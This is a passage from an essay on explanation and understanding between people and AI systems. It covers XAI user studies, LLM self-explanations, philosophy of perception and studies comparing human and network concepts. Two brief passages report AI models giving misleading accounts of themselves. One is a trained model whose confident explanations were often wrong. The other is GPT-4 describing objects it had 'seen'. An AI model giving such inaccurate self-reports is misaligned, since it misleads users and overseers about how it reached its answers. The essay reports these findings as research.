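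Listeners also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose Charlie is cross with Bob for arriving late, and Bob wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is also a reason. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, because Alice would have mentioned it. Recipients therefore work out much of what they learn from an explanation themselves. This only works well if the explainer chose the words with the recipient in mind.

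Usefulness alone doesn't make something an explanation. Harding and colleagues repeat Salmon's old example of a man who takes birth control pills. Learning about the pills may make us less surprised that he hasn't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason.

### Being told why and understanding why

Knowing a cause may not be enough for understanding either. Páez imagines someone who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows why the planet is warming, but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez concludes that the person doesn't understand why the planet is warming. If so, an expert's word can give someone knowledge of a cause without giving them understanding.

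Some philosophers, including Salmon and Lewis, have held that understanding why something happens is simply knowing its causes. They could reply that the television viewer does understand a little, and lacks only more knowledge of the same kind. An expert could tell him that the gases trap heat and that particles from a large eruption block some sunlight. Understanding would then pass from one person to another like any other knowledge, though he would need to be told more facts.

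The tenant's case supports this reply, since one sentence from the plumber was enough, but the tenant already had the background to use it. The undergraduates who sorted physics problems by appearance had presumably heard about the conservation of energy many times. They had received the knowledge in some sense but couldn't apply it where it was needed.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If knowing a cause includes being able to use that knowledge in new cases, Páez's viewer doesn't fully know the cause, and both sides can agree about what he is missing. If it doesn't, a recipient has to build understanding from what they are told and what they already know. Either way, we would have to ask the viewer new questions to find out whether he understood.

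People can also come to understand something without anyone stating an explanation. Páez mentions the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches one may grasp why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even if they couldn't put it into words.

### Understanding as the aim of explainable AI

Páez argues that researchers trying to make AI systems explainable should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of a particular decision by a complicated network. Understanding doesn't require complete accuracy. For example, a map of an underground railway distorts the distances between stations, but it helps people find their way because it gets the lines and connections right. Some errors still prevent understanding, as when someone blames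 vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused.

He also points out that researchers often build explanations that suit themselves rather than the doctors or parole officers who will use the system.

Páez therefore favours simple models that approximate the network, as long as the people who use them know where they fail. He sees the resemblance of these approximations to scientific models as a strength, though Mittelstadt and colleagues had criticised them for it. He is less keen on methods that only let people change the inputs and watch the outputs. People who do this may notice a pattern, but without some idea of how the system works they can't tell whether the pattern will hold when the data change.

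His claim that true causal explanations are out of reach is now too strong. Nanda and colleagues later gave one for their small network, and researchers have traced parts of much larger networks. But the rest of his argument holds. Even if researchers had a complete and true account of a medical AI system, the doctor would still need an explanation she could use.

### Thinking that one has understood

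We can't find out whether people have understood an explanation just by asking them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that tested their grasp of each mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

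One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker doesn't want to hear about radio waves. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel that they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners also seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding just after someone has explained something to them.

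### Filling the gaps in an explanation

People also read things into explanations of AI systems that aren't there. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. It had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31. The participants saw three displays, one at a time:

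- a chart of how much each of Alex's details had raised or lowered his score
- the smallest changes to his details that would have produced a better score
- curves showing how his score would change if one detail varied and the others stayed the same

For each display, the researchers asked which details had mattered most, whether a certain detail had counted for or against Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to reach a score of 50. No display had enough information to answer all four questions. The participants generally read the displays correctly, but they rarely noticed when one lacked the information to answer a question. Seven of the nine assumed that the details in the list of smallest changes had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged a detail's importance by the size or shape of its curve.

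These assumptions would often be sensible if a person had chosen what to show. If a friend at the bank told Alex to pay off one loan, he could reasonably conclude that the loan was his main problem, just as Bob could conclude that the birthday didn't matter. But a program had searched for the smallest change that worked, without accounting for what Alex might infer from the result. The participants may have interpreted the chart as if a person had chosen what it showed.

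More information didn't reliably correct them. They kept many of their assumptions when they saw all three displays together, and also when a chatbot fetched the right display for each question. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first points out what the current display can't show, and then supplies one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either the chart or the curves. Afterwards, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The participants recognised this as often as the table shows:

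| Help that participants received | Chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The display only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out the display's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied a suitable display | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The people who used a chatbot had heard many times that a display couldn't answer their question, so some of their improvement may have come from learning to choose "cannot tell" more often. This can't explain all of it, because people who saw the chart also did better on the questions it could answer, improving from 67.6% to about 80%. They gained most from a conversation that dealt with what they had misunderstood, which a one-way transfer of information can't do.

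### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The most direct recent test compared people's predictions with and without an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older language model, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, a volunteer who had seen its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might have to predict its answer about a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

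The explanations hardly helped the volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and practice might account for some of that. Their average confidence, though, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They did best when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer treated this as conclusive evidence of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

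The study had only 28 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and the results may differ by task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but that there was much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use AI models as stand-ins. Hong and Roth also did this, and found that explanations improved the predictions of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15. But on the questions that people had also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so the gains from explanations are weak evidence of how much they would help people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026)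 warns that AI stand-ins can bypass the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), all the observers were AI models. Training a model to explain itself made its explanations useful to weak observers but misleading to strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

An explanation might fail because it is wrong or because people can't use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by inventing an AI system whose rule they knew exactly. It sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a dip. The lines had other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed the explanation, which highlighted part of the line. Some participants saw highlighting that covered exactly the right stretch. For others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70%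 or 55% of the highlighting fell on that stretch. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 lines, with feedback, and then predicted the system's decisions on 20 more.

People who saw perfectly placed highlighting predicted 69% of the decisions correctly, compared with 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% in the other groups. Guessing would have scored 50%. Correct highlighting helped, but of the 51 people who saw it, only 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and many of the rest were close to guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could state the rule. Even in the group with the worst highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the system worked.

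Baer and colleagues gave every group an explanation, so they couldn't measure how much the highlighting helped overall. But their results make it hard to think of explanation as a simple transfer of knowledge, because everyone in the best group received the same correct information and fewer than half could do much with it.

### What the recipient can do afterwards

An explanation is better judged by what the recipient can do afterwards that they couldn't do before. The tenant should be able to apply the plumber's answer to the bathroom radiator, but should also realise that it doesn't explain why the kitchen tap drips. A fair test would use new cases, since anyone can repeat an answer they have just heard. It would also compare people who received the explanation with similar people who didn't, and give little weight to how confident they felt.

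This test works in the same way for people and networks. If a researcher explains a network to a colleague, the colleague should be able to predict what it will do with inputs she hasn't seen. The explanation of the network that adds on a clock does well, because a reader can work out which wrong answers will come closest to being chosen. Hewitt and colleagues' new word "likely" does badly, because people who can use it to get a certain kind of answer still can't recognise one. When a network receives the explanation, researchers can test it by giving it new problems. The explainer doesn't need to pass on anything it knows or has experienced, since a tenant could learn about trapped air from a leaflet.

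The right test depends on what the explanation is for. Bob needs to make a good decision about his roof, Alex needs to know what to change before he applies again, and someone checking a system's safety needs to predict its rare mistakes. Understanding a system also takes more than predicting it well. Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but described the wrong rule, so their predictions might have failed as soon as the system was given a different kind of line.

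Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is true, either. People predicted eclipses for centuries with false theories of the heavens, so researchers have to check separately whether an explanation is faithful.

These studies also don't show that AI systems explain themselves worse than people do. Hong and Roth's volunteers learned little from GPT-4's explanations, but none of them tried to predict a person's answers using that person's explanations. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that they might have struggled with that too.

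## Does explanation require shared perceptual experience?

A leaflet about air trapped in a radiator makes sense to a tenant partly because the tenant has felt hot and cold metal. Some philosophers have argued that words can't explain certain things, such as what a colour looks like, to anyone who hasn't had the relevant experience. A network may have no experience of any kind. If explaining always depended on shared experience, people and networks could explain very little to each other.

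### Scarlet, Mary and the bat

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), told a story about a studious blind man who tried to learn the meanings of colour words from books and friends. The man eventually boasted that he understood "scarlet". When a friend asked what it was, he replied that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought the man was bound to fail. We define a word by listing the simpler ideas that make up its meaning. We can define "rainbow" for someone who has never seen one by describing its shape and the order of its colours, as long as they know the colours. The idea of scarlet isn't made up of simpler ideas, so the only way to get it is to see the colour. Locke invited anyone who disagreed to try conveying the taste of a pineapple in words.

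Locke didn't think that learning the cause of a sensation would teach someone what it is like. Some of his contemporaries explained light as a mass of tiny globules striking the back of the eye. Locke replied that a blind man could understand this explanation perfectly and still have no idea what light looks like.

*Aligning sensations* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026) describes a study in which sighted people, like Locke's blind man, strongly associated the sound of a trumpet with red. One possible reason is that both are rousing, and another is that trumpets used to remind people of soldiers in scarlet uniforms. People can pick up some associations of this kind without sight. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.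 So Locke's blind man may have learned something true about how scarlet affects people, but it wouldn't have helped him pick out a scarlet coat.

The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar argument in 1982, in a passage that appears in *The Qualia Problem*. He imagined a scientist called Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees colours, she seems to learn something new. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, because Mary already knew all the physical facts about colour vision and still learned a new truth about it, which is what it is like to see colours.

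Jackson later rejected his own argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He came to think that someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce what red looks like, even though this seems impossible. But under either view, Mary can explain a great deal before she leaves the room. She knows which wavelengths from the sky reach the eye and how they lead a person to say "The sky is blue", so she can explain why people say this even though she has never seen blue.

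Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose an animal that almost everyone believes has experiences, but whose main sense is unlike any of ours. Most bats find their way by making rapid, high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. We can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in our mouths, but we learn only what it would be like for us to behave like a bat.

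Nagel thought scientists could learn how a bat's nervous system works without sharing the bat's experience, just as a Martian without sight could understand lightning. Physicists understand lightning better when they stop relying on how it looks to people. He thought experience was different, because if we leave out the bat's point of view, we leave out what we wanted to understand.

Nagel ended by proposing that researchers narrow the gap by developing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to creatures that can't have them, without relying on imagination. They could begin by trying to explain to a person born blind what seeing is like. Nagel thought comparisons such as likening red to the sound of a trumpet were of little use, but he hoped that the structure of perception would be easier to convey. For example, a blind person can learn that orange lies between red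 and yellow. He expected such descriptions to leave something out. But he later denied, in *Objective bat phenomenology*, that he had claimed we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat, and said that discoveries about bats' experiences were exactly what he had meant.

### Why the bat turned right

Explaining what a bat's experience is like is a different task from explaining why the bat flies as it does. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second. If an echo returns 10 milliseconds after the call, the sound has gone to the object and back in that time, so we halve the total distance:

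distance = (343 × 0.010) / 2 ≈ 1.7 metres

Suppose the bat calls again a tenth of a second later, and this time the echo takes 8 milliseconds. The object is now about 1.4 metres away. The bat has covered a fifth of the original distance in a tenth of a second, so at this speed it will hit the object in another four tenths of a second unless it turns.

Suppose a bat turns right, and someone asks why it didn't turn left. We could answer that echoes from the left came back sooner, so the nearest obstacle was on that side. This is the kind of contrastive explanation Miller found people want, and it also supports predictions. If researchers could delay every echo by 2 milliseconds, a bat that judged distance only by the delay should behave as if obstacles were about 34 centimetres further away than they are. Someone deaf from birth could follow this explanation as easily as anyone else.

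One might object that this explanation leaves out a cause. Nagel accepted that experiences cause behaviour, so the bat may turn partly because of how the wall seems to it. We often explain people's actions this way, as when we say someone snatched their hand off a radiator because it hurt. But a person who had never felt pain could still learn that pain makes people pull away, and could use this to predict what they will do. They would lack knowledge of what pain is like, which is the kind of knowledge Mary lacks. Nagel denied only that an account of what experiences do tells us everything about them, so he could accept the explanation of the bat's turn.

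The same distinction applies to a network. Two researchers could disagree about whether an image recogniser experiences anything and still make the same predictions about what it will do. The account of the curve detectors would be equally good either way. So we can't tell from a successful explanation of a network's behaviour whether the network has experiences.

Seeing the same picture as a network isn't enough to explain its behaviour. People can clearly see the panda in an image that a network classifies as a gibbon, but they still don't understand why it makes that mistake.

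### What people born blind know about animals

Experiments with people born blind show how much someone can learn about a sense they don't have. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. They compared which animals each group tended to put together. They also measured how easily the sighted participants could put each kind of similarity into words by checking how often those participants used the same words to label their piles.

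In the table, an agreement of 1 means the two groups ranked the pairs of animals identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. A higher score in the last column means the sighted participants' labels matched more often.

| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
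| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colour, although colour was the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. The sighted participants sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white, pink and grey, but the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly from sighted people's descriptions, because if they did, the two groups should have agreed most about colour.

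Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This doesn't work for colour, because different kinds of animal, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white. The blind participants' other answers fit this account. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do.

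Reasoning from an animal's kind sometimes gave a more accurate answer than looking at the animal. Sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, but the scales are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55% said that sharks have scales, while 75% of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

Locke could have explained the difference between shape and colour in another way. He thought a blind man could understand a description of a statue but not of a painting, because the man knew shapes by touch. Similarly, "round" may mean much the same to blind and sighted people, while someone who has never seen white may connect the word only with other words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully rule out this explanation.

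On either account, someone who lacks a sense can learn a lot from an explanation that connects the unfamiliar signal to things they already understand. This matters for networks that process signals people can't sense, such as the output of an electronic nose. A list of which sensor readings lead to which answers would be hard to learn. People would probably do better if they knew what kind of substance produces each pattern of readings and why.

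### Reasoning about colours without seeing them

People born blind often lack particular facts about colour but can still explain why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes Johns Hopkins experiments in which only half of the 20 blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with almost all of the 19 sighted participants. Yet the blind participants were confident that two bananas would be the same colour. Both groups also expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought this less likely for two books.

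The researchers then asked about things nobody could have seen or read about. Participants imagined an island with objects such as green gems that the islanders used for power and yellow devices that sprayed chemicals. For each object, participants judged how likely the next one of its kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers. Both groups expected natural objects of the same kind to share a colour, and expected the same of manufactured objects whose colour served a purpose.

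The two groups also gave similar reasons for the colours of familiar objects. When a colour had a function, as with stop signs, about half of each group said it was a convention, and about a quarter said it made the object easier to see. So the blind participants could apply what they knew to new cases and explain why it was true, which is good evidence that they understood it.

Blind people may not use their knowledge of colour as often as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups. Similarly, a network may be able to state a fact about colour when asked, but that doesn't mean the fact influences how it classifies a picture.

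### A language model takes the same test

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, and having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair. For example, it was useful for a fairy-tale book but not an instruction manual, and for fruit sweets but not painkillers.

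Hauptman and colleagues compared participants' answers with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people. The average correlation with the reference group was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people, while the correlation between people and GPT-4 averaged 0.50. Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers when the colours served a purpose, so text evidently contains a lot of information about how colourful things are.

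The results were less uniform when Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with those of the blind participants but at only 0.23 with those of the sighted participants, a correlation that could easily be due to chance. Yet the blind and sighted participants' differences correlated with each other at 0.51. Hauptman and colleagues think this means GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what an object is for, as people do, or relies on having processed a vast amount of text.

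People and GPT-4 also gave reasons for their answers. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, and one blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", although it had never seen one and had presumably picked up the phrase from people who had. A model's talk of seeing things is therefore weak evidence that it sees anything, and can mislead users about how the model reached its answer. The blind person's reason was the most useful of the three, because it would help someone guess how colourful a toy or a cereal box is.

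### The shape of a colour wheel

Language models can also learn some of the structure that Nagel hoped to describe. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The pairs came from earlier studies with people and covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin). The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six areas.

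The ratings for colour even reproduced the colour wheel. When similar colours are placed close together, they form a ring that runs from red through orange to yellow and eventually back to red. The ratings for musical notes produced a spiral, because notes rise steadily in pitch but each one also resembles the note an octave below. Marjieh and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on how much information about perception language contains, since a better model might extract more.

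This shared structure can support explanations. Suppose a model recommends orange cushions instead of blue ones for a red sofa because it treats orange as closer to red. A user can understand this reason and check it by looking at the colors. But the similarity ratings don't show how the model arrived at them, so they can't establish that the model's explanation is faithful.

A model's ratings of how similar colours are can't show what colours look like to it. If six hues were spaced evenly around a wheel (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), a person whose experiences were all shifted by one place would see red things as yellow, yellow things as green, and so on. Red and yellow things would still look fairly similar to this person, and red and cyan things would still look like opposites, so their ratings would match everyone else's. Real colours aren't spaced so evenly, and more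 detailed ratings might reveal some shifts of this kind. But ratings describe only how colours relate to one another, and a system could produce them without experiencing any colours at all.

### What text leaves out

Models do less well on some other sensory questions. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of words with people's, including ratings of how strongly each word relates to a particular sense or part of the body. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, and furthest from them on movement-related features. Models also trained on images gave more humanlike ratings on visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this study as a way to separate what language contributes to people's concepts from what the senses contribute.

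Models can get better at rating how words relate to the body without having one. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes later work by Wu, Conde and colleagues, who substantially improved models' ratings by training them further on some of the human ratings. The paper notes that the models' original poor ratings are consistent with the idea that models can't fully grasp words like "kick" without a body. But those ratings may also have been poor partly because people rarely write down how much a word makes them think of a part of their body.

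*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that the larger GPT models it tested gave ratings closer to people's, though some differences remained. GPT-4o, for instance, gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. All these models are now old, so newer ones may not have the same gaps, but even closer ratings wouldn't show that a model has perceptual experience. Training on images may also help a model explain its answers about pictures, because it can then refer to details that the user can see.

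### A map of smells

Most people can smell but often lack words for what they smell, whereas a blind person can know colour words without seeing colours. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Principal Odor Map, in which a neural network positions scented molecules in a way that preserves the relationships people perceive between their smells. The map is useful for several tasks.

Suppose the network predicts that a new molecule will smell like two familiar ones. A researcher can explain the prediction by showing that the new molecule lies close to both on the map, and then let the recipient sniff the familiar ones. The recipient can recognise what the two smells have in common even without a word for it. Someone with no sense of smell could use the same distances to predict which molecules other people will find alike. But to explain why the network put the new molecule close to those two,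 the researcher would have to find out which of the molecule's features the network relied on.

Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that labels can change how well people distinguish unfamiliar patterns by touch. If the same is true of smell, people who learned names for regions of the map might begin to notice differences they had missed.

The map also predicts how odours affect smell receptors, brain activity and behaviour in distantly related animals. Researchers can therefore use it to help explain why an animal approaches one substance and avoids another, even if they can't imagine how either smells to that animal.

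## How far do human and machine concepts differ?

The Principal Odor Map is useful because the network behind it puts two smells close together when people find them alike. Researchers can compare concepts in other areas the same way, by checking whether people and a network group the same things together, without asking anyone for a definition.

### Picking the odd one out

One way to find out how someone groups things is to show them three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an early collection of such choices, covering 1,854 objects, and explains that the third object affects which two people pair. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but pair the milk with wine if wine replaces the table, because both are drinks. Two objects count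 as similar if people pair them whatever the third object is.

There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so researchers test a small sample. A program then gives each object a few dozen scores, called dimensions, that together predict the choices. Suppose there were only two dimensions, one for being food and one for being red:

| | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 3 | 1 |
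| Lettuce | 3 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 3 |

The program calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their food scores, multiplying their red scores and adding the results. The tomato and the lettuce get 9, the tomato and the fire engine get 3, and the lettuce and the fire engine get 0, so the fire engine is the odd one out. If the tomato scored 1 for food and 3 for red, it would be paired with the fire engine instead. In practice the program infers the scores from the choices, and people name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

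### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can also compare two networks directly through their activations. A network's activations for an item are a list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space. The positions in two networks aren't comparable, because the numbers mean different things, but an item may still have the same neighbours in both. Suppose two networks place five items along a line:

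| Item | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | wolf | 0 | wolf |
| Wolf | 1 | dog | 1 | dog |
| Goose | 7 | duck | 5 | duck |
| Duck | 8 | goose | 7 | canoe |
| Canoe | 10 | duck | 8 | duck |

The networks give the same nearest neighbour for every item except the duck, so they score 80%. If we compare the *k* nearest neighbours of each of *n* items, two unrelated networks should score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average by chance, which here is 1/4, or 25%.

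Five items are too few to rule out luck, even though a score of 80% looks much better than 25%. Of the 120 ways to shuffle the five names in network B, ten give a score of 80% or more. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score only about 1% on average.

This measure ignores how far apart things are. If the dog and the wolf were a thousand units away from the other three in network B, every item would still have the same nearest neighbour. To compare whole arrangements, researchers use global measures, which take all the items into account at once.

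### Whether networks are becoming more alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that ideal forms lie behind the things we see. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their claim that networks with different training are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Their reasoning starts from the fact that photographs and sentences both record events in the same world. A good model of that world would place two events close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict, which one can measure as

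PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Suppose snow appears in 10% of scenes, a sledge in 2%, and both in 1.5%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in only 0.2%, so they occur together 7.5 times as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of 7.5 is about 2. One network could learn this association from photographs and another from captions, if caption writers mention what the photographs show.

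*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* rejects the Platonic version partly because a pattern of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues could presumably answer that the networks converge on the same knowledge of the pattern. It matters more whether the networks are converging at all.

Huh and colleagues found that the more capable a language model was, the more its arrangement of captions resembled an image network's arrangement of the matching pictures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the measurements. First, larger networks represent each item with more numbers. When there are thousands of numbers per item but only about a thousand items, some global measures show a resemblance between networks that have nothing in common. Second, larger networks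 tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only resemblance beyond what 95% of the shuffles produced, so the 80% in the duck example would count as zero.

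They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The numbers below are correlations between a language model's capability and its resemblance to the image models:

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | the whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | the ten nearest items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

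So more capable models agree more about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their whole arrangements are converging. They don't agree on how far apart neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models converge on neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models. They regard their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours. They don't know why only the neighbours converge.

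A correlation of 0.85 means that agreement about neighbours rises steadily with capability, but the models could still disagree about most neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that this agreement may reflect only what is useful for particular tasks, and so doesn't support any conclusion about a single reality behind the data.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

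Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on a distinction that no person can describe. Similarly, two dogs probably agree about which lamp posts smell alike, though their owners can't smell the similarity. Networks also have similar training methods, and often much of the same data, which people don't share.

Some evidence suggests that networks can become more like each other without becoming more like us. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that an image network's training data and task affected how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices, but its size and design had little effect. If that still holds, making networks larger won't by itself bring their concepts closer to ours.

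*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives a reason to be more hopeful. Chen and Bonner took hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and compared them with scans of people's brains. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the ones that most resembled brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its resemblance to the brain. In vision, then, networks seem to share with us largely the same dimensions they share with one another. But our brains respond to many patterns that we can't name or reason about, so a dimension can resemble brain activity without being a human concept in Freiesleben's sense.

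### How people and models sort objects

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among objects from people and as many from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 was given short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision was shown pictures of them. The researchers worked out 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 that explain people's choices. Of ChatGPT's dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one, as did 42 of Gemini's. This is a fairly lenient test, because two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

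The models' dimensions differed from people's mainly in what they emphasised. People had dimensions for white, red and black, which both models lacked. The models' categories tended to be narrower. ChatGPT separated vegetables from fruit, livestock from wild animals, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini had a dimension for insects where people had one for animals and another for disgusting things. These distinctions are easy for people to understand, and Du and colleagues note that people may treat vegetables as part of a broader category of food.

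ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions fits what Xu and colleagues found about language models and the senses, but it may also be partly due to the descriptions, which identified the kind of object but not how a particular one looked. When Du and colleagues used descriptions of the individual pictures, the language model's choices became more like people's. Both models are now several generations old.

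In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The dimensions underlying people's choices were mostly about what things are, while more of the network's were about how things look. The similarities found for people and for the network had a correlation of 0.55.

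One of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals. Mahner and colleagues tested the network's dimensions by highlighting the parts of pictures that activated them and by generating new pictures to activate them strongly. The results generally fitted the names people had given the dimensions. But when the team compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart picture by picture, the network scored some animals very low and some cages and wire mesh very high. A researcher who had checked only the highlighted pictures could easily have concluded that the network had the concept of an animal.

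The network also often made the same choice as people for a different reason. If both choose a spoon as the odd one out from a spoon and two birds, "because the spoon isn't an animal" may explain the person's choice well but not the network's, which may have depended on the shape or the background. Agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that people and a network share the concept used in an explanation.

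### Broad and narrow categories

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, asked whether the gap between human and machine concepts depends on how broad a category is. They had people pick the odd one out from three quite different things, three things of the same kind, or two things of one kind and one of another. They then compared the majority's choice with the choices of several image networks. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time.

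| Question | Networks as first trained | After training on human-like choices | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
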